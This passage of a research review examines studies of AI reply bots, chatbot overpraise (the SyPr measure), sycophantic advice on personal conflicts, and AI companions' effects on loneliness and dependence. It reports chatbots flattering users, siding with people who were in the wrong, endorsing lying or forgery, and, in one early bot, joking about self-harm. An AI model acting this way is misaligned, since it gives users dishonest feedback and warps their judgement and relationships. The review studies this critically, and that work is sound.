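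Few followers are likely to have mistaken the agent for the influencer. In a separate survey of 300 people, 83 per cent said that a tagged reply came entirely from AI, with minimal or no involvement from the influencer. Gao told Levitt that people "still feel the human touch". If so, the reply matters because it comes from the account of someone followers admire. The effect was stronger among loyal followers, when the reply was relevant to the comment and sounded like the influencer, and when the influencer had seldom answered before. If the influencer had already replied in person somewhere under the post, an AI reply had no detectable effect.

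The effect was also larger when fewer AI replies appeared under a post. Gao attributes this to influencers seeming desperate when they answer everybody. A rare reply might also make people feel chosen, even though software picked them. Faster replies were more effective too, although Gao suspects that a reply within a second would put people off. The researchers did not have enough data to find the best speed or rate.

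These followers mostly wrote more comments under someone else's posts, which is quite different from writing more poems. Influencers who adopted the agent also posted more often afterward than similar influencers who did not. They may have had more time, or the extra comments from followers may have encouraged them. But influencers chose whether to adopt the agent, and those planning to post more had the most reason to do so. Even if the agent caused the increase, it gave the influencers no feedback of its own.

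### Unwanted praise and constant agreement

For *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,946 exchanges with Weibo's comment bot from the "Robert Victims Alliance", a community of more than 390,000 people who share the bot's replies. Most of the posts the bot replied to were about relationships, daily life and identity, or study and work. The rest were about fandoms, social events, sexuality and other sensitive subjects.

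Software that scores the tone of text rated many users' reactions to the bot's replies as more positive than their original posts, particularly when the bot had answered an unhappy post with encouragement. But some users who had written cheerful posts became angry even when the reply was supportive. Others felt mocked when the bot repeatedly answered ordinary posts with exaggerated praise.

A tool for detecting abusive language gave the bot's replies low scores for abuse because the bot rarely used rude words. But an early version of the bot had joked about self-harm to a user who complained that someone had confiscated their razor blades. A platform that checks only for insults would miss both this reply and the praise that felt like mockery.

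People submit exchanges to such a community because they find them funny, touching or offensive, so the collection can't show how often the bot upsets people. They also wrote their reactions for other members to read, which may have made the reactions more dramatic. The collection does show that praise can annoy its recipient, especially when nobody asked for it and the post gave no reason for it.

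On SocialAI, bots respond to every post. Yu and colleagues analysed 883 public comments about the app before their diary study. Risks came up most often, in 238 comments, many of which predicted an internet full of bots or said that AI followers could not provide real social contact. Only 36 described the app as a source of support. Some people saw it as a place to rehearse, and one put draft tweets into it to see how the bots reacted. Many of the commenters may never have used the app, so their comments are better evidence of what people think of it than of how it affects its users.

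None of the 20 diarists had used SocialAI before their week with it. The researchers found 17 passages about feeling popular and 24 about feeling supported, compared with 80 about replies being too alike and 41 about shallow emotional connection. Diarists typically felt popular in the first days. Later, they more often described tiredness and emptiness, and one wrote on the fifth day that they felt lonelier than without the app.

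One diarist missed the debates of real groups and wrote that the bots' constant agreement "makes me lose the desire to communicate". Another disliked the bots asking whether she had found inspiration yet, and wrote, "I feel pressure to think of something worth posting about". She knew that no person was waiting for her next post, but her reaction still fits the idea in cognitive evaluation theory that feedback can feel controlling. A third diarist felt guilty that the bots kept producing replies for his amusement.

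A study of 20 people is good at discovering reactions but poor at measuring how common they are. If 10 per cent of users feel guilty towards the bots, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen users does so is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88.

If 10 of the 20 diarists said they were tired of the app, the true share among users could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. The sample also wasn't random. The researchers recruited the diarists through an American university and its contacts, and most were under 35. The number of passages doesn't show how many people had a reaction, because one person could mention the same annoyance every day.

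The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that bots caused the fatigue. People may tire of any new app they have agreed to use and write about every day. Someone who downloads SocialAI because they want company might enjoy it for longer, and someone who dislikes it would normally stop using it. The diaries do give a plausible reason why early enthusiasm could fade, which is that the compliments are repetitive.

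### Rarity, labels and human audiences

The four kinds of machine feedback differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Who receives it | How rare it is | Whether it is labelled | Whether other people see it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Authors, mostly those who asked | About 40 per cent of requests | Yes | Yes | More responses from people, no overall rise in posting |
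| Oda and colleagues | Reddit authors who did not ask | One award each | Only on the bot account | They see the badge, but not the giver or message | No detectable rise in activity |
| *When Influencers Delegate Replies* | Followers who commented | About 5 per cent of comments | Yes | Yes | More comments on the influencer's later posts |
| Yu and colleagues | Every user who posts | Dozens of replies to each post | Users know that all followers are AI | No | Feeling popular, then fatigue |

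The Reddit awards were rare but had no clear benefit, so rarity alone does not explain the differences in the table. The studies also differ because an influencer's followers already have a relationship with the person whose account replies to them, whereas the Reddit accounts were strangers. The better evidence that rarity matters comes from within the influencer study, where AI replies had more effect under posts with fewer of them. But the number of AI replies was not randomly assigned, and posts that attract many replies probably differ in other ways.

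Labeling the source as AI or human does not seem to determine the outcome either. Followers responded to replies with a clear AI tag, while Reddit awards that appeared to come from a human did not increase posting. The label did affect whether people wrote back to thank the giver, which suggests it matters more for starting a relationship than for getting people to produce more work.

Whether other people can see the feedback may matter more. If a bot comments on the harbour poem on Weibo, the poet's friends may see the comment and add their own. The same comment on SocialAI can lead only to more comments from bots. This also makes public bots harder to study, because a poet who then writes more may be responding to the friends. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports two experiments on simulated platforms. People who saw AI summaries of a discussion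 wrote better comments, but they engaged less with the discussion and their comments became more like the summaries. A bot's public comment might likewise influence what the poet's friends say about the poem, so that their replies partly repeat the bot's comment.

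## How much chatbots praise, and what flattery does to judgement

When the harbour poet pastes a draft into a chatbot, no friends see the reply, as they might on Weibo, so nobody is there to disagree if the chatbot calls an ordinary poem remarkable. Researchers have measured how often chatbots praise people more than they deserve, and have run separate experiments on how flattery affects people's judgement.

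### Measuring excessive praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured excessive praise with SyPr, which subtracts the praise a contribution warrants from the praise the chatbot gives it.

A language model first goes through the chatbot's reply sentence by sentence. It picks out the sentences that praise the user, sorts them by whether they praise the person, the process or the outcome, and gives each an intensity between 0 and 1. Adding up the intensities for one target gives the observed praise, P. The researchers then assign two more numbers between 0 and 1. V is the quality of the user's contribution, and E is the quality they would expect from that user. For a mathematics problem, V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The warranted praise is

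W = α / (1 + e^−(β + γ(V − E))).

W, the praise a contribution warrants, rises as the contribution exceeds expectations, but never goes above α. β sets W for a contribution that is exactly as good as expected, and γ sets how quickly W changes when the contribution is better or worse. The excess is P − W, or zero if W is larger. SyPr is the weighted sum of the excess for the three targets. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies as excessive or not, and the team fitted the parameters to part of these labels.

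Suppose that α = 2, β = −1 and γ = 4, which are invented values, and that the harbour poem has a quality of 0.5. The chatbot praises the poem in two sentences, with intensities of 0.3 and 0.7, so P = 1. If the user is an experienced poet with an expected quality of 0.7, then

W = 2 / (1 + e^1.8) ≈ 0.28,

and the excess is 0.72. If the user is a beginner with an expected quality of 0.2, W is about 1.10 and the same reply contains no excess praise.

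The researchers tested four models on 13,200 combinations of a simulated user, a contribution and a prompt. In half of them, the user added "What do you think?" after the contribution. The table gives the percentage of replies that SyPr classed as excessive.

| Model | All replies | Contribution only | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
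| Qwen3 30B | 29.0 | 20.4 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3 | 29.1 | 35.6 |

The two halves were the same size, so the overall rate should be the average of the other two columns. This holds for three of the models, but for GPT-5.4 the average is about 11 per cent, so the published 15.1 per cent may be a mistake. All four models overpraised more when the user asked for an opinion, as a poet with a draft normally does.

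The subject mattered even more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9 per cent of its replies on moral reasoning, compared with 1.3 per cent on economics and 0.3 per cent on chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7 per cent. A chatbot can call almost any moral argument thoughtful, but it can find little to praise in a wrong chemistry answer. Poems are like moral arguments in this way, though the researchers did not test creative writing. Much of the excessive praise described ordinary contributions as unusually insightful or nuanced. Praise for completing a task was more often proportionate.

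Praise also varied much less than the contributions deserved. The researchers sorted replies into ten groups by warranted praise. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose about 200-fold from the lowest group to the highest, from 0.04 to 8.12, while the praise it gave rose only about fourfold, from 0.43 to 1.87. A poet who gets slightly warmer praise than last time therefore learns little about whether the new poem is better. The annotators judged only whether praise was excessive, not whether there was too little, so the figures for the highest group don't show that GPT-5.4 praised good work too little. High warranted praise means only that a reply could contain a lot of praise without seeming excessive.

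People disagree about what counts as excessive praise. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two researchers who labelled the replies had a kappa of 0.74. Two outside teachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, had a kappa of 0.58 with each other and averaged only 0.45 with the researchers. Still, given one reply that the teachers considered excessive and one that they did not, SyPr scored the excessive one higher about 84 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 did so about 70 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it to judge flattery directly.

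The rates are less certain than that ranking. When the researchers read a sample of Claude's replies, they judged 18.6 per cent of the replies excessive, and 29.6 per cent of those on moral reasoning. SyPr's figures were 12.0 and 41.9 per cent. The conversations were also short, and praise that suits a first exchange might be excessive by the fiftieth. Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but does not give a separate figure for praise.

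### Beliefs, motives and values

SyPr measures what chatbots write, not how it affects people. Suppose a chatbot calls an ordinary poem about a harbour "strong" and "nuanced". The poet may believe this and overrate the poem. They may start writing to get more praise, a change of motive that could happen even if they suspected the praise was empty. Or they may come to value different things in poetry, such as the solemn vagueness that seems to earn the most praise.

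An honest editor could correct a poet's false belief that a poem is good by explaining what is wrong with it. The same explanation might not affect a poet whose values had changed, because they would think the editor was looking for the wrong things. A poet whose motive had changed might agree with every word and still go back to the chatbot. Most of the experimental evidence concerns beliefs, but these are beliefs about personal conflicts and politics, not creative work.

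### Feeling surer of being right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on personal conflicts. The 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members judge each other's disputes. Members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of actions on a list that included lying and forgery. Cheng told WYSU (2026), a public radio station, about a user who had kept someone waiting on a video call for 30 minutes because the user wanted to see them suffer. Some models called this hurtful, while others suggested that the user was merely setting a boundary.

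The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a supportive or critical chatbot about a real conflict of their own.

People who got support considered themselves more in the right. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about 2.0 and 1.5 points in the two experiments with imagined disputes, and 1.0 in the one with real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had received criticism.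 The effects were smaller in real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. In the real conflicts, support might have raised people's certainty by half a point and criticism lowered it by half a point, or criticism might account for the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as support. No one established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so support may have made some participants surer of something true.

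People trusted a reply less and rated it lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the label did not detectably weaken the reply's effect on how right they felt. The harbour poet might therefore think less of a chatbot's praise than of a friend's and still come away with an equally inflated opinion of the poem. Replies had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser objective, and participants often described the supportive chatbots as objective or fair.

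In three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, with 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183 participants, people discussed political issues with chatbots, some of which flattered them and some of which disagreed with them. The flattering chatbots mainly offered agreement and validation, and nobody showed them any work. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that these chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves more favourably against others. People learn almost nothing about how they compare with others from a conversation about politics, so the participants had no good reason to raise their opinion of themselves.

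If agreeing with people about politics can do this, calling someone a gifted poet presumably can too. Fogg and Nass's experiment with a flattering computer also suggests this. But a poet who thinks well of a poem right after a compliment won't necessarily misjudge it a month later, when deciding whether to send it to a magazine.

### Preferring the chatbot that agrees

Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem of their own with one of three chatbots. One validated what they thought, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the experiment, reports that people found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained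 their thinking in more depth.

Longer replies are some evidence of effort, but people whose views come under attack may write more just to defend themselves. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't. The result for the popular model is perhaps more important. It had much the same effects as the validating model, which suggests that people get a good deal of validation from chatbots without asking for it. This also complicates Rathje and colleagues' experiments, two of which included a chatbot without special instructions. If ordinary chatbots already validate people, comparing a flattering chatbot with an ordinary one will understate the effect of flattery.

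Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference. People rated supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones, and said they would be about 13 per cent more likely to return to the supportive chatbot with similar questions. The researchers did not check whether anyone went back.

Wanting to return to a chatbot is a motive for using it, not for the creative activity itself. A poet might talk to the chatbot more often but write as many poems as before, for the same reasons. If the poet instead began writing mainly to have something to show the chatbot, their reason for writing would have changed. Detecting that change would require something like the free-choice measure, taken when the chatbot is unavailable.

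The preference for validation may also depend on what people want. Someone upset about a relationship often wants comfort, whereas a poet preparing a competition entry has a reason to want criticism and could ask for it. Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to merely agree reduced replies that supported a user's delusions by 73.8 per cent. If one instruction can do that much, getting people to give it is the harder problem, because many would not choose to.

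### Handing over value judgements

Changes in values are harder to study in a short experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic supplied the data and employed two of the four authors.

The researchers consider a value judgement distorted when it no longer reflects the person's own values. Anthropic gives the example of someone thinking about leaving a job who, after talking to Claude, starts to put titles and pay ahead of the creative fulfilment they really care about. Conversations seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when people hand over to Claude their moral judgements or questions about what matters to them.

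Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for AI to distort a user's value judgements as mild if the user occasionally asked for its opinion on moral questions, and moderate if the user treated it as a judge of right and wrong, as in "tell me if I'm a good person". They rated it as severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgement, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic's summary gives rates of roughly 1 in 70 conversations for mild cases, 1 in 210 for moderate ones and 1 in 2,100 for severe ones. At 100 million conversations a day, a round number the researchers use for illustration, there would be about 48,000 severe cases daily.

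Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations. In a test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of those given by human raters, a loose standard on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter a lot when cases are this rare. A rate of 1 in 2,100 is about 4.8 in 10,000, so if the model wrongly rated one conversation in 10,000 as severe, about a fifth of its severe ratings would be mistakes.

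In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. Anthropic emphasises that users asked for these judgements and that Claude did not push them in a particular direction. But people who freely ask for an opinion, poets included, can still be influenced by it more than they realise.

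The rates were highest for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8 per cent had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (the researchers also looked for false beliefs and for actions against the user's values). In the creative arts, which made up about 14 per cent of conversations, the rate was below 1 per cent. This is only mildly reassuring, because the categories were not designed to detect flattery about creative work. The researchers counted ordinary sycophancy only as a mild risk of false belief, and these rates leave out mild cases. A poet who let Claude decide which poems were good would be handing over a judgement of taste, which fits poorly into categories about right and wrong.

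The researchers found no confirmed case of a user's value judgements becoming distorted, but they could confirm one only if the user expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would have little reason to complain, because nothing would seem wrong by their new values. The study shows that people sometimes hand over value judgements to chatbots, but it provides almost no evidence on whether their values change when they do.

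A similar preference appeared in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where users showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions that were not their own, which is unsurprising because regret was often one of those signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Moderate or severe potential for distortion also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were rating it.

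### The case for warmth

Some people know that a chatbot's praise is unearned and want it anyway. In TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, a woman called Claire says she enjoys the approval "even as I'm rolling my eyes". Another, Jade, photographed the night sky and asked an AI what she was looking at. She says its enthusiasm let her be "that bit more excited about being curious". Nadia had to revise for a master's exam three weeks after her father died, and found that Claude gave her the mix of grief counselling and exam preparation she needed. Jade and Nadia got both encouragement and practical help, so we can't tell from their accounts which kept them going.

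The argument for flattery is most plausible for beginners, who may need encouragement to keep writing long enough to learn. Wrongly believing that their first poem is good helps them if it keeps them writing, provided they stop believing it before making a major decision, such as giving up a job to write. None of the experiments on sycophantic advice tested this, because none followed people as they learned a skill.

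In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its content. Both supportive and critical replies came in warm, human-like versions and neutral, machine-like ones. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A developer might therefore be able to keep a chatbot's warmth and remove its unearned approval. The chatbot could give the harbour poet a friendly reply, mentioning what changed since the last draft and saying plainly that the ending doesn't work, much as research on praise from people would recommend. But these participants read a single reply about a stranger's quarrel, so the experiment doesn't show whether warm criticism would keep a beginner writing.

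The appeal of flattery can also wear off. Everyone TechRadar spoke to who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult period eventually found its validation artificial or hollow. Luca, who had valued the "cheerleading" when his employer did not appreciate him, later reduced it in the settings. The journalist found these few people by looking for users who liked the encouragement, so their accounts can't show how common this is.

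ChatGPT had been supporting Abbey against a difficult manager, but when she pasted in a conversation, it began validating the manager instead, and she lost her trust in it. A poet could deliberately test a chatbot's praise in a similar way, by submitting a poem they know is bad or by presenting their own poem as the work of someone they dislike.

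## Trials, long-term studies and surveys of AI companions

People who talk to the same chatbot every evening for months may get bored with it, come to depend on it or start comparing their friends with it. An experiment with a single conversation can't detect these changes, so several research teams have run trials lasting weeks, and a few have followed users for about a year.

### Assigned use and chosen use

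In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (typing, talking with a neutral voice or talking with a more engaging one) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked).

People who talked to the chatbot by voice at first seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among those who used it most. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, though they tended to be less dependent. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people.

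The researchers chose the format and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. If lonely participants chose to talk longer, heavy users would be lonelier on average even if ChatGPT had no effect on loneliness. The finding that the voices' advantage shrank with heavier use is uncertain for the same reason. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether people would have been less lonely without it.

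### Wanting and liking

Heavy use of an AI companion doesn't show that people enjoy it. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people with a drug addiction, for example, can want the drug more and more while enjoying it less.

The distinction matters because economists and platforms often infer what people prefer from what they choose. If the harbour poet opens a companion app every evening, the company may conclude that the poet values the conversations. But the poet may no longer enjoy them much and find it hard to stop. Or the poet may enjoy every conversation and still think, looking back, that the evenings would have been better spent writing.

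Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether how much people want to talk to AI can differ from how much they like it. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants discussed emotional and personal topics, and others debated government policy.

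The versions differed in how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers, v, that went with relationship-seeking behaviour, and added it to the model's internal state h as the model wrote:

new h = h + λv.

At λ = 1 the model joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences. At λ = 0 it behaved as usual, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers could vary the behaviour in small steps by adjusting λ. They estimated that a typical model released in 2025 behaved like their version at λ = 0.28.

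Participants rated each conversation out of 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. After that, ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the others rose by 0.19. By the twentieth session the gap was therefore about

11 − 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 4 points.

The relationship-seeking versions were no more helpful in participants' eyes, either at the start or later.

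Signs of wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions also scored about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they felt less understood by the model over the weeks.

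These are imperfect measures of wanting. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad that something is over without feeling driven to go back to it. Participants also followed a fixed schedule, so the trial didn't record how often they would have returned by choice. The researchers did offer them extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent took it. The odds of accepting were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to a model only once, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

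Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how their own ratings of wanting and liking the AI changed. Both ratings rose for 45.2 per cent of participants and both fell for 18.1 per cent. For 13.8 per cent, liking rose but wanting did not. The remaining 23 per cent wanted the AI more but liked it less, which the researchers describe as a sign that dependency may be forming.

That 23 per cent is less alarming than it looks. Adding up the groups, wanting rose for 68.2 per cent of people and liking fell for 41.1 per cent. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the share of people with both changes would be about

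0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 0.28.

The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together. Ordinary fluctuations in people's ratings could account for many of the 23 per cent. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed the worrying pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, the figure was one extra person for every 11.

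As warmth increased, liking, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked around λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, perhaps because a machine that claims a rich emotional life unsettles people. Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but a month with them made no detectable difference to emotional health or loneliness.

A company would have picked a friendlier model if it had asked these participants to choose on the first day rather than the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, when relationship-seeking is most appealing.

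### Short-term relief from loneliness

AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) used experiments because earlier studies had mostly interviewed people who already used the apps and presumably liked them. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an AI built for practical tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seems to explain much of the benefit.

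A two-week trial by Li and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result. According to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), nearly 300 first-term university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a very supportive AI companion or wrote one sentence about their day, every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and chatting with the companion did no better than writing the sentence.

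The difference between the two results may come from how the researchers measured loneliness. Someone can feel better after a conversation without feeling less alone over a fortnight. The human partners in the student trial also had an advantage because the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But a fellow student might become a friend or introduce you to other people, and a trial that ruled this out would omit much of what makes human company valuable.

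### How many people use companions

Estimates of companion use depend heavily on the question. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). About 93 per cent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the companion users must have had one too. In a survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

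Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found a similar figure among the adults taking part. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used an app designed for companionship. In the United States, about three quarters of teenagers have tried a companion. But in a survey of 1,060 teenagers, only 12 per cent had used one for emotional or mental health support, so having tried a companion is evidently a poor indicator of having a relationship with it.

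### Why a link with loneliness does not show direction

Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The companion may have made them lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with other people. Lonely people may also be more likely to try a companion. Or something else, such as moving to a new city, may cause both.

Loneliness probably leads some people to AI companions. Stanford researchers studied more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and found that those with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, according to digit.fyi.

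Following the same people over time lets researchers check which change comes first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which people who used chatbots socially became lonelier later, and lonelier people later used chatbots more. The two effects could reinforce each other. But a breakup between two surveys could also make someone lonelier and lead them to use a chatbot more, and the surveys would show both changes but not their cause.

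*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, 217 described them in terms of companionship, up from 173. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later and to tell it more about themselves. This fits the idea that a habit can turn into a relationship, though the people who weren't reached again may have had a different experience.

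Zhang and colleagues also found that people who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations of wellbeing. The path from chatbots through lost human contact to wellbeing therefore amounts to about

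−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations.

The researchers measured human contact, chatbot use and wellbeing in the same survey a year later, so the order of events is uncertain. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot. Once they accounted for chatbot use in the later survey, use at the start did not predict wellbeing a year later.

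Many supposedly long-term studies can't trace such changes. RC Trust's *only time will tell* describes a review by Pi and Hunter of 17 longitudinal studies of AI companionship. None of the studies defined "longitudinal", and few tracked how behaviour or wellbeing changed during the study rather than only comparing the start with the end.

### Loss, attachment and addiction

In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role play, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that these users tended to mourn the old companion and value the new one less. In further studies, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Another app, Soulmate, closed later in 2023. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) found that some of its users grieved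 as they would for a person, while others hardly minded. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that companies' changes to these apps deserve study in their own right, since the relationships can affect users' wellbeing.

Researchers disagree about whether such reactions amount to attachment. In psychology, an attached child or partner seeks out a particular person when upset, resists separation from them and draws enough security from them to explore the world. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* treats companions as unusually strong targets for these tendencies, partly because people turn to them for comfort. Comfort alone is weak evidence of attachment, because people also get it from music or a hot bath. Grief at losing a companion is better evidence, since it suggests that users don't regard another chatbot as an adequate substitute.

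A critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* (2026) examined 12 studies and concluded that they had established neither true attachment to AI nor a distinct addiction to it. Addiction normally involves losing control over a behaviour and continuing despite serious harm. High scores on a questionnaire about chatbot use don't show this, particularly if someone who uses a chatbot all day for work would also score highly. Other critics have objected that there is too little evidence that people's lives are impaired. Calling every strong habit an addiction would label many healthy people as ill, though people with real problems could go without help if the possibility of addiction is dismissed altogether.

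Better questionnaires may settle part of the dispute. Andree Hartanto, a psychologist at Singapore Management University, told Research@SMU (2026) that without good measures, researchers can't tell whether they are studying "attachment, dependency, liking, trust, or general technology use". His team tested a scale for attachment to AI on 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States and developed a separate one for dependency. Such scales can distinguish these reactions but can't by themselves show that any of them is harmful.

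Kirk and colleagues' results suggest something milder than addiction. Their participants were ordinary adults who talked to the AI for a few minutes a day, and the researchers found no general decline in wellbeing from relationship-seeking versions of the AI. They suggest that the more likely harm is displacement, where time with the AI replaces something better. They also warn that their results may not apply to vulnerable people.

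### Changed expectations of other people

A companion could also change what people expect from friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested this with chatbots that gave personal advice. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They also felt less need to discuss it further (d = 0.26).

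A larger trial of 1,364 people lasted three weeks. Participants had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no assigned chatbot. By the end, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. They did not spend less time with other people.

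The drop in satisfaction is small, the researchers treated it as exploratory, and it is only a comparison between an affirming chatbot and a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues considered whether the conversations had led people to blame their friends, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not increase blame. They think people were comparing their friends with a chatbot that understood them without any effort on their part. People who felt that the chatbot understood them nearly as well as others did were also less satisfied with their social lives. That analysis relied on differences the researchers had not assigned, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop.

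The same comparison could affect how writers feel about human readers. If a companion appears to understand every poem at once, a friend who asks what a poem's harbour stands for may begin to seem slow. The friend's question might still be more useful than the companion's response, because it shows the poet where a reader gets lost. But no one in these experiments showed the chatbot creative work, so this idea remains untested.

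Three weeks of affirmation did not make people rate themselves more highly compared with the average person, although a short conversation about politics with a flattering chatbot did in experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The studies differed in their topics and comparison chatbots, but their results give some reason to doubt that such effects simply build up with use.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 per cent chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Each conversation had lasted only three turns, so people were choosing on first impressions, which Kirk and colleagues found to favour warm models.

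### Motivation and creative work

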